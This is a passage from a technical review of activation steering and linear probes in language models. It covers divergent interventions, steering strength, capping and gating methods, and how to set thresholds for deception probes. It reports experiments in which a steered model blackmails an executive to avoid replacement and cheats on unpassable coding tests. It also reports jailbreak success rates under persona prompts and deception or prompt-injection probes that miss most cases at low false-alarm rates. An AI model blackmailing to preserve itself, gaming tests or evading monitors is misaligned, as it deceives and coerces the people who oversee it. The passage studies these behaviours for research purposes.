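and decides by the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. One natural activation is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The decision flips, and a researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the class.

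Every number in the edited activation occurs naturally in its position, and the activation's norm, 3.5, lies between the norms of the two natural activations, 2 and 4.5. Only the difference h₁ − h₂ shows that the activation is unnatural, because it is always zero on natural inputs and is now −2. A thorough check would therefore have to include directions along which natural activations hardly vary. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

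Divergence can also make a correct hypothesis look false. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and replaces h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. The network should now answer "true", but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false".

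The network does represent its two inputs separately, but along axes rotated by 20 degrees. A swap along those axes produces (0.60, 1.28), the natural activation for (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". In this example, the failed swap led to the wrong conclusion and also created a divergent representation, (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces.

### When divergence does no harm

Many conclusions still hold when an edit falls outside the natural distribution, if the edit doesn't affect later layers. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. Adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. Earlier estimates for random perturbations suggest that most of a small random edit may be of this kind.

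An edit can change a transformer's output even if the weights map its direction to zero, because most layers rescale their input first. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and has the same length, the rescaling shrinks the original activation to 71% of its former size. Grant and colleagues' general definition covers this case because it counts an edit as harmless only if the full computation that follows gives the same output with and without the edit.

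They also describe a layer that responds only to the sign of a value. If that value normally rises together with another part of the activation, changing it from 2 to 7 while leaving the other part alone creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The layer's output stays the same because both numbers are positive. A researcher who wanted to know where the model stores the value would still reach the right conclusion, even though the representation is divergent.

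The harm depends on what the researcher claims. In the four-number network, adding the difference of means makes the network answer A, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. But the network does not normally use u₃ to tell A from B, so a researcher who claimed that it did would be wrong. If an edit changes the computation at an intermediate layer but its effect disappears before the output, it can undermine a claim about that layer without undermining one about the output. To test a claim that a direction has no effect, a researcher has to push along it.

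Grant and colleagues offer an approximate test. It finds natural activations close to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and isolates the part of the edit that lies off the surface. The researcher can then test whether this part affects the output. Grant and colleagues warn that the test may fail, especially for dormant changes, and they have no method that classifies divergence as harmful or harmless for every claim.

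Their evidence that divergence matters in practice comes from artificial data. They trained a small network to sort activations into ten classes, then searched for the directions that encode two underlying variables. They trained one version of the search only to produce the predicted outputs, and the other to keep each edited activation close to the average natural activation with the same values of the variables.

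Both versions had almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 99.7% and 99.9%, but the earth mover's distance was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Grant and colleagues also ran the search on one group of classes and tested the result on another, and the version with less divergence did better. Divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. The two versions differ in their whole training objective, so divergence may not be the cause of the poorer transfer. But high accuracy on the original test didn't show which set of directions would work better on new classes.

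### The case for large interventions

Researchers have good reasons to leave the natural range. In ordinary text, concepts occur together, so observation alone can't show which of them drives the output. Separating them requires combinations that ordinary text rarely or never contains. Biologists do something similar when they remove a gene or make a cell produce far too much of one protein. Requiring every edited activation to look natural would rule out many of the most informative experiments.

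A large edit is also a good test of whether a direction is sufficient for an effect. If adding the direction produces the effect in a context where the concept was absent, and adding other directions of the same length doesn't, some part of the later layers must respond specifically to that direction. A large edit makes this response easy to distinguish from noise. It makes a negative result more convincing too, because a direction that has no effect when the edit is large is unlikely to have one when the edit is small.

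An edit of natural size can fail even if the direction matters. Later layers may dampen the edit. McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B return to its task while the steering continued, which is consistent with dampening. Features are also imperfect. If a feature captures only half of how the model represents Texas, setting it to zero leaves the other half in place. Pushing the feature below zero, outside its natural range, can compensate for the half it misses.

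Grant and colleagues cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) as their example of extreme scaling, for multiplying feature values by up to 15. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a network of 30 million features that substitutes for some of the model's components. They used this network to diagram how features lead to an answer. These diagrams are only hypotheses about the real model, so the researchers tested them by changing the features in the real model.

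Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to their diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They suppressed groups of features by clamping them to a negative multiple of their original values. Clamping a feature from 5 to −10, for example, changes it by 15, three times the change from setting it to zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

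General damage from an oversized edit would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the feature names and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. However, some of the agreement between the effects and the diagram is automatic, because their method holds features before a chosen layer at the edited values, so direct effects on those features must match the diagram. They consider the effect on the model's output the most important evidence.

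Lindsey and colleagues had an even better control in an experiment on rhyme. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". They suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", editing one token at a time. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break, where the diagram showed the model planning the rhyme. A large edit was therefore not enough by itself to change the word.

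Neither experiment shows how much the features contribute at their natural values. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with places that aren't US states, they sometimes needed larger injections to change the answer. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the computation already under way. The changed answer doesn't show whether the larger injection overcame a real mismatch or opened a route that the model wouldn't otherwise use.

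The best way to find out is to start with a natural value and increase it. For the California features, the obvious starting value is their activation in the prompt about Oakland. If the answer begins to shift at that value, a larger edit only makes an existing effect easier to see. If nothing happens until the edit is far outside the natural range, a hidden pathway becomes more plausible, as in case 1 of the small network. This isn't proof, because later layers could also be dampening the effect of smaller edits. Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether the edit switches on units that stay off for natural inputs, which would help distinguish these explanations.

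The choice of outcome also matters. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports how much steering at every layer, with strengths of 0.5% to 5% of the norm, raises the projection onto an emotion's vector. Some of that rise is inevitable because the edit itself adds to the projection. Steering at 5% per layer in a 24-layer model also adds a total of 1.2 times the norm, if the norm stays constant.

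*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steers a model toward mathematical concepts, then has the same model reread the finished text without steering, so that the measured projection excludes what steering adds directly. It reports the shift in projection in standard deviations of the same measurement on unsteered text. In one 32-billion-parameter model, a strength of 0.36 moved the text 0.35 standard deviations toward the concept. In a related experiment, which steered texts about a narrower concept toward a broader one, the text no longer moved in the intended direction at strengths of 1.3 and above. At those strengths, a large projection during steering is little evidence that the concept is in the text.

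### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used weak and strong steering to study how representations of emotions affect behavior. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion's average and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. They express steering strength as a fraction of the layer's average residual stream norm.

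Their preference experiment used 64 activities, such as writing poetry or helping someone commit fraud. The model chose between pairs of activities, and its choices gave each activity an Elo rating, the type of score used to rank chess players. Before any steering, ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

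Sofroniew and colleagues then added emotion vectors at a strength of 0.5 to the tokens describing half of the activities. On average, the blissful vector raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if two activities were equally rated before steering, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss.

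The experiments on misbehavior used much weaker steering, from −0.1 to 0.1. In one scenario, the model plays a company's assistant and learns from emails that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. At a strength of 0.05, the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and the "calm" vector reduced it to 0%. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when steered at −0.1 along the "desperate" vector and in about 70% at 0.1.

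The blackmail study reports natural activations in standard deviations from the mean of more than 6,000 transcripts, but it plots the effect of steering against strength as a fraction of the norm. Because the units differ, a reader can't tell from the two graphs whether a steering strength of 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary or an extraordinary level of desperation.

The list of 64 activities allows a rough comparison because it includes a value for the blissful vector on each one. The values range from −0.019 to 0.038, and their standard deviation, calculated from the list, is 0.0125. The list doesn't include the unit, but elsewhere Sofroniew and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's norm. If the list also uses cosine similarity, its values are on nearly the same scale as the steering strengths.

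| Steering strength | Where they used it | In standard deviations across the activities | Relative to the highest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Examples of blackmail and cheating | 4 | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | Strongest steering in those experiments | 8 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | Preferences | 40 | 13 times |

By this estimate, the preference experiment went far outside the natural range and the misbehavior experiments were much closer to it. The comparison is crude because the activities are short phrases, and single tokens in longer texts probably reach higher values. Desperation in a blackmail scenario may also be far stronger than bliss in a list of tasks, in which case a strength of 0.05 could be ordinary.

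A large effect at a steering strength of 0.5 doesn't show how much the emotion matters naturally. The gap between the least and the most blissful activity is 0.057, about a ninth of that strength. If the effect were proportional to strength, this gap would account for only 24 Elo points, while the activities' ratings range from 521 to 2,885. The effect could be steeper at low strengths, so the true figure may be higher. Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how preferences change with strength, and their results at low strengths are a better guide to the natural effect.

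At 0.5 the model may also lose track of what it is judging. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people while steered toward bliss at 0.3, it called the fraud delightful. At 0.5 it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Part of the 212 points may therefore come from the model responding to a pleasant tone without considering the activity. Still, across 35 vectors steered at the same strength, the change in ratings closely followed each emotion's natural correlation with preference (r = 0.85). The size of the edit can't explain that pattern, so the experiment is good evidence that the directions influence preferences, though poor evidence of how strongly they do so in ordinary use.

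Unsteered runs also support the blackmail result. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times, and versions with higher natural desperation generally led to more blackmail. Stronger steering didn't always increase blackmail, however. Along the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined, because the angrier model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Testing only at 0.1 would have been misleading about the effect of weaker steering toward anger.

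Steering also differs from natural emotion in how long it lasts. The desperate vector's natural activation rises and falls within a transcript, peaking where the model reads a panicked email or plans the blackmail. Steering adds the same amount throughout the evaluation. Every token could therefore stay within its natural range while the transcript's average level of desperation was one that never occurs without intervention. Detecting this requires comparing the average over each steered transcript with the averages over natural ones, as well as checking single tokens.

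## Does keeping steering inside the natural range give better control?

Several methods use natural activations to decide how far to steer, or whether to steer at all. In the papers that introduced them, most did better than adding a fixed amount of a steering vector. It is harder to tell whether staying in the natural range was the reason, because some of these papers tried only one or two fixed strengths. A fixed strength outside the workable band either does almost nothing or ruins the text.

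### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limit the projection of a model's activations onto a single direction, the assistant axis. They had three models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and then answer as themselves. At each layer, the axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation in the roles it fully adopted. A high projection means the model is behaving like its usual assistant persona. The projection stayed high in conversations about coding, but fell when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

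Capping puts a floor τ under the projection (v is the axis, scaled to length 1):

h′ = h − min(v · h − τ, 0) v

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the edit raises the projection to τ. With τ = 1, a token with a projection of 5 stays at 5, and a token at −4 is raised to 1, an increase of 5.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between fewer harmful responses and good benchmark scores. They note that the average response of the unmodified assistant also lies near the 25th percentile.

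That is surprising because most of the responses came from role-play prompts and the axis points from the roles toward the assistant, so the assistant's average should be near the top of the distribution. Perhaps the percentiles run down from the assistant's end. A floor at the 25th percentile would then lift three quarters of these projections instead of one quarter, which is a much larger intervention. Anyone reproducing the method should check this first.

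Capping had to cover several layers. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues tested them on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to go along with a harmful request. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and the combined score on four benchmarks (instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence) did not drop. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. If the two capped models started in that range, 26% to 35% of attempts would still succeed.

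The combined score adds up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. The researchers also chose the floor and the layers using the same tests they used to report results, which makes the best setting look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

Lu and colleagues compared capping with the model without steering. In an earlier experiment, they added the axis at every token of one middle layer, and this also made harmful responses much rarer. But their main results don't compare the two methods, so they show that capping works but not whether it works better than adding a well-chosen amount. Position on the axis also doesn't fully predict behavior. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful responses after playing the demon.

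### In-Distribution Steering

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set a limit on many directions at once and steer as strongly as the limit allows. The method has four steps:

1. Split a set of prompts into those where the model already shows the target behavior and those where it doesn't. The steering vector s is the difference of means at the last token of the prompt.
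2. Keep only the directions along which these activations vary most, enough to cover 40% of their total variance.
3. Measure how far each activation in the target group lies from the group's center, counting distance along each direction in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance). The 95th percentile of these distances is the limit.
4. At every token, add αs with the largest α that keeps the result within the limit. If no α does, use the one that brings the activation closest to the center.

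The last step only requires solving a quadratic equation. Suppose the target group is centered on (0, 0) and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two independent directions, so 95% of the group lies within 2.45 of the center. The steering vector has length 1 and points along the first direction.

| Starting activation | α | Steered activation | Distance from the center |
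|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 0) | 6.45 | (2.45, 0) | 2.45 |
| (−4, 2) | 5.41 | (1.41, 2) | 2.45 |
| (−4, 3) | 4 | (0, 3) | 3 |

The first activation passes through the center of the group and stops at its far edge. It counts as in-distribution, but only one natural activation in twenty lies that far out. The second starts to one side of the center and reaches the edge sooner, so it gets a weaker edit. The third cannot reach the target region by moving along s, so it stays out of distribution.

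The method also ignores the directions that make up the remaining 60% of the variance, so an edit could be extreme along them without affecting the measured distance. Natural activations vary least along these directions, and the unnatural part of the edit in Grant and colleagues' cancellation example lay along such a direction. Even so, Vogels and colleagues found that keeping more of the variance made steering worse, which they attribute to distances becoming unreliable in many dimensions.

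They compared the method with adding the difference of means at fixed multipliers of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, which steers only when a projection is below a calibrated threshold. The scores below are for written answers, averaged over six models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. The positive score is the share of answers lacking the target behavior that steering corrected, and the negative score is the share of answers already showing the behavior that steering spoiled.

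| Method | Hallucination | Myopic reward | Refusal | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 7.7 |
| Difference of means, multiplier 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means, multiplier 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.6 |

On each task, at least one simpler method did about as well as In-Distribution Steering. But MERA failed on refusal, and the fixed multipliers had little effect on the other two tasks. In-Distribution Steering was the only method that worked on all three, which is useful to someone who doesn't want to search for a new strength for each task.

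Vogels and colleagues gave the baselines less chance to do well than their own method. They calibrated MERA's threshold on text messages labeled as spam or not, then used it for every task. They tried no fixed multiplier above 1.5, although their own method often steered more strongly than that. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over all layers and tokens was equivalent to a fixed multiplier of 1.5 on refusal, 2.6 on hallucination and 4 on myopic reward. A fixed multiplier of 3 or 4 might have closed much of the gap on myopic reward.

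The 95th percentile isn't a sharp boundary either. When Vogels and colleagues loosened the limit in Gemma-2-2B, steering became slightly more effective.

### A percentile that decides whether to steer

A steering vector computed for one purpose can damage unrelated tasks, even at a strength that suits its intended task. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* therefore uses a percentile to decide whether to steer a prompt. Its method, COBRAS, rotates activations toward those of desired answers and away from those of undesired ones. For truthfulness, the desired and undesired answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false reference answers.

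Before the model answers a prompt, the method scores how far the activation at the prompt's last token lies from the activations it learned from. It then finds r, the share of reference prompts with a lower score, and multiplies the steering strength by

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.8, a prompt at the 70th percentile gets full steering and one at the 90th gets half. A prompt more unusual than every reference prompt gets none. The same steering strength applies to the whole answer.

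The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with and without a gate. COBRAS uses the percentile formula with p = 0.8, while the other two methods use a simpler gate based on the distance to nearby activations. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Method | Gate | Truthful and informative answers | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | n/a | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
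| Difference of means | No | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Difference of means | Yes | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer, a rotation method | No | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| SphericalSteer | Yes | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS | No | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS | Yes | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

The gate restores almost all the lost accuracy but lowers truthfulness by 2 to 3 points. It restores accuracy mostly by turning the steering off. With p = 0.7, it left an average of 7% of the steering strength on GSM8K and none on MMLU. These results are good evidence for not steering on unrelated prompts, but they don't show that steering is harmless when it stays within a natural range.

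GSM8K and MMLU were also easy to recognize because their prompts began with worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts did not. Natural Questions is a harder test because its real search queries were given in the TruthfulQA format. Without steering, accuracy on Natural Questions was 67.1%. As p rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 62.1% to 66.3%, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.9% to 60.3%. The simpler gate can be sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut GSM8K accuracy under COBRAS from 47.5% to 11.6%.

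COBRAS beat seven other methods on most tasks in its main results, which don't use the gate. The study swept COBRAS's strength from 0.1 to 1.0. For baselines with a comparable strength setting, it tried a few values for each model and reported the best, and for the rest it used published settings. This is fairer than using a single fixed strength, but the study still tried fewer settings for the baselines than for COBRAS. On TruthfulQA, COBRAS led the best baseline by 4.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is within the variation between runs.

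### CorrSteer: natural activation as a dose

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, take the steering strength from the natural activations of SAE features. At each layer, they find the feature whose activation correlates best with success on a task. They average its activation over the successful answers and add that amount, c, along the feature's decoder vector d while the model generates:

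h′ = h + cd

Because this is an addition and not a clamp, a feature that is already at c ends near 2c.

For most tasks, Cho and colleagues also base c on peaks. They take the highest activation in each answer, average these peaks, and add the result at every generated token. A feature that would naturally be strong for one or two words then stays strong throughout the answer. Using peaks made steering unstable on math problems with long solutions, so there they averaged activations over all tokens instead.

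They varied the strength in Gemma-2 2B when steering it toward refusing harmful requests:

| Multiple of c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Cho and colleagues describe a multiple of 1, the natural average, as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting matches it on every measure and beats it on at least one. But 0.5 and no steering at all are also Pareto-optimal. Going from 0.5 to 1 raised refusals of harmful requests by 6 points and refusals of harmless ones by 12. Many users would therefore prefer a lower multiple than 1. The natural average is a sensible place to start a search, but the table doesn't show that it is the best setting. It also leaves little margin for error, since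 refusals collapsed at twice the natural average.

Steering at a natural strength can still badly damage performance if it uses the wrong features. When Cho and colleagues replaced the chosen features with random ones, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Presumably they set the strengths in the same way, so each random feature was steered by an amount typical of its own activations.

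With one feature per layer, CorrSteer raised MMLU accuracy in the same model from 52.2% to 55.5%. Adding a difference of means reached 55.1%, and SPARE, another SAE-based method, reached 55.0%, so the three are practically tied. CorrSteer led by more on refusing harmful requests, with 74% against 65% for SPARE and 43% for the difference of means. But this test had only 108 training samples, and the difference-of-means score had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. The comparison gives only one score for each method, rather than scores at several strengths, so it can't show whether another strength would have helped the baselines.

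### Does the norm need to stay natural?

Adding a steering vector usually makes an activation longer. Some methods therefore rotate the activation toward the vector without changing the activation's length. The 2026 paper *Selective Steering* reports that this is essential.

Suppose an activation of norm 100 is at right angles to v, and we want its cosine similarity with v to be 0.7. Rotation gives it a projection of 70 onto v and shrinks the rest of the activation from 100 to 71. Adding 98 units of v gives the same direction but leaves the rest at 100, so the norm grows to 140.

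The next layer usually rescales its input, so it receives the same vector in both cases. But it adds its output to the unrescaled stream, and the same output changes the direction of a stream of norm 100 more than one of norm 140. After rotation, the original content is also smaller relative to what later layers add, which could weaken the text's influence on the model's output.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* compared steering by rotation with steering by addition in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When both produced the same cosine similarity at every token, rotation affected the target behavior more if the similarity was low, but it consistently did worse on perplexity and MMLU accuracy. The study then varied the norm separately from the direction. Under strong steering, a modest increase in norm substantially reduced perplexity. At a cosine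 similarity of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every repetition. With weak steering, a slightly smaller norm tended to help the target behavior and hardly affected quality.

Results from the same study support the interest in rotation. Linear classifiers identified properties such as sentiment just as well after every activation was scaled to length 1, but did little better than chance when given only the norm. The tested concepts are therefore encoded almost entirely in the activation's direction. The norm still appears to affect how well the model works after a strong edit.

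Natural norms also vary. In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, their standard deviation was typically 10% to 15% of the mean, and Gemma's norms varied more. For Llama and Qwen, a 20% increase is therefore 1.3 to 2 standard deviations, which is unusual but not extreme. The 40% increase in the example above would be 2.7 to 4.

Keeping the norm natural also doesn't prevent damage. SphericalSteer and COBRAS both rotate activations, which preserves the norm, yet without a gate they reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K to about 1%, while adding a difference of means left it at 15.8%. The methods didn't steer equally strongly, so this doesn't prove that rotation is worse than addition.

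### Which changes are costly?

Rotation isn't the only way to reach a given cosine similarity at a fixed norm. In a space with thousands of dimensions, countless activations meet both conditions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the one that changes the rest of the activation least, with some changes counting more than others. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, they minimize

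(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from reference text. When natural projections onto different directions are unrelated, the formula multiplies the squared change along each direction by the average squared natural projection onto it, then adds up the results. It therefore penalizes a change more along directions where natural activations are usually large. If all directions had the same weight, the solution would be a plain rotation.

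In-Distribution Steering divides by natural variation, while this formula multiplies by it, so the two methods can differ on which edit is worse. The table compares a 2-unit change along two directions, both with a natural average of zero. For In-Distribution Steering, the table shows how much the change adds to the squared distance of an activation that starts at the center.

| Natural variance along the direction | Cost in Nguyen and colleagues' formula | Cost in In-Distribution Steering |
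|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2² × 9 = 36 | 2² ÷ 9 = 0.44 |
| 1 | 2² × 1 = 4 | 2² ÷ 1 = 4 |

In-Distribution Steering measures how unusual the steered activation is, so it penalizes changes along directions in which natural activations vary little. Nguyen and colleagues prefer those changes because they want to protect whatever the model represents often or strongly. Their formula does not penalize movement along a direction in which natural activations are always zero, although any such movement is unnatural. The edit is harmless if later layers ignore that direction, but the formula gives no protection if a hidden pathway responds to it.

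They tried several strengths of each method and compared accuracy on general benchmarks at strengths where the methods changed the model's behavior equally often. This is a fairer test than comparing them at one fixed strength. Their method kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than plain addition.

But plain rotation did nearly as well. In four models, the success rate of Nguyen and colleagues' method, averaged over steering strengths, was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than rotation's, and its accuracy was within 0.3 points. With only 100 questions per benchmark, accuracy differences this small could easily be noise. The weighting by natural activations therefore contributed little, and most of the method's advantage over addition must come from something it shares with rotation.

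It has the same fixed norm and fixed final cosine similarity as rotation, and the fixed cosine similarity is the more likely cause. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* also tested addition adjusted at each token to reach a set cosine similarity. This method preserved output quality best of the five in the paper's overall comparison, even though it lets the norm grow. Plain addition instead gives every token the same push, including those whose activations already point in the desired direction.

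Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their measure of damage and accuracy on six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. This supports the weighting less than it seems to, because stronger steering increases almost any measure of an edit's size and also lowers accuracy. An unweighted distance might correlate just as well.

### What is worth preserving

The evidence is strongest for steering only the activations that need it. With ordinary additive steering, a gate that does this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on math problems from 16% to 49% and lowered truthfulness by 2.4 points. No other use of the natural distribution in these studies had such a large benefit with so small a drawback, and the gate worked with several steering methods.

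Moderate evidence supports controlling where each token ends up along the steering direction instead of moving every token the same distance. Capping, In-Distribution Steering and a fixed cosine similarity all do this in some form, and all gave good results. The exact limit seems to matter less. Capping worked best with a floor at the 25th percentile of one distribution, In-Distribution Steering worked slightly better beyond the 95th percentile of another, and a fixed cosine similarity need not correspond to any percentile.

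The evidence that keeping the rest of the activation natural gives better control is weak. Strong steering worked better with a somewhat larger norm than with the original norm, and weighting changes by natural activations worked barely better than rotation. These results don't rule out a benefit from staying close to the natural distribution in all directions at once, because none of the methods enforces that. In-Distribution Steering comes closest, but it checks only the directions that account for 40% of the variance.

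## When does a probe's score count as firing?

A probe only reads activations, so it cannot push them outside the model's natural range. But the claim that "the deception probe fired" depends on a threshold that someone chose.

### Why 0.5 is not a neutral threshold

Researchers usually convert a probe's raw score into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

output = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

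Counting the probe as firing when this output exceeds 0.5 picks out texts that probably have the property only if the property is as common in use as it was in training. Suppose half of the training texts were deceptive, and the outputs are accurate for that mixture. If only one text in 1,000 is deceptive in use, the odds of deception are 999 times lower at every output. An output of 0.5 then means a 0.1% chance of deception, and the output would have to reach 0.999 for deception to be as likely as not.

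In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) chose their thresholds from data instead. They gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some prompts, replaced an earlier step's result with a wrong one. They then used a linear probe to tell the corrupted prompts from the clean ones.

Goel and colleagues' default threshold maximizes the detection rate (the share of corrupted prompts above the threshold) minus the false-positive rate (the share of clean prompts above it). They also define a "conservative" threshold, the 99th percentile of the scores of clean prompts, and a "loose" one, 0.7 times the default. In one Qwen model, the default was 0.595 and the conservative threshold was 0.584, so the conservative threshold was slightly easier to exceed, which they acknowledge can happen. Calling it the "99th percentile of clean prompts" would avoid the misleading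 implication that it is stricter than the default.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary inputs

The 99th-percentile rule is one case of a general convention. The researcher picks an acceptable false-positive rate α, runs the probe on a reference set of ordinary inputs, and sets

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the reference scores

A share α of the reference set then scores above τ, so the false-positive rate on that set is fixed in advance. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, use this rule to check whether a picture came from a particular image generator. They score 10,000 of the generator's pictures held out from training and set the threshold so that 1% of them score above it.

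The underlying idea is the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes as maximizing the probability of detection while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a level chosen beforehand. The researcher can set the threshold without examples of the target, but needs them to measure how many the probe detects.

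A quantile threshold, such as the 99th percentile, also selects the same prompts under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The loose threshold in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 0.7 times the default, changes depending on whether one multiplies before or after the logistic function converts raw scores to outputs. Multiplying the default output of 0.595 by 0.7 gives 0.42. The corresponding raw score is 0.385, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 0.27, which the logistic function converts to 0.57.

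### What AUROC leaves out

Papers often summarize a probe's performance with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

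Suppose 5% of ordinary inputs score higher than every target, and the other 95% score lower than every target. The AUROC is 0.95, because each target scores higher than 95% of ordinary inputs. But at any false-positive rate below 5%, the probe detects none of the targets. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even if the probe fails at every threshold with a tolerable false-positive rate.

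A deception probe came close to this pattern. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and had a language model check the agents' reports against records of what they had done. They fed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations to detect three kinds of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. They used neutral turns to set the probes' thresholds and tested the probes on runs by Gemini agents.

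| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Runs with false claims detected (37 runs) | Runs with any of the three kinds detected (39 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |

The probe has a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false-positive rate it misses four out of five runs with false claims. There are so few of these runs that each one changes the detection rate by almost 3 points, so the exact figures are uncertain. However, the rise in detection between false-positive rates of 1% and 5% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

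*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which an agent reads tool results containing planted instructions and probes predict whether it will carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate may also arise because the AUROC compares single attempts, while each case combines up to ten attempts at the same task.

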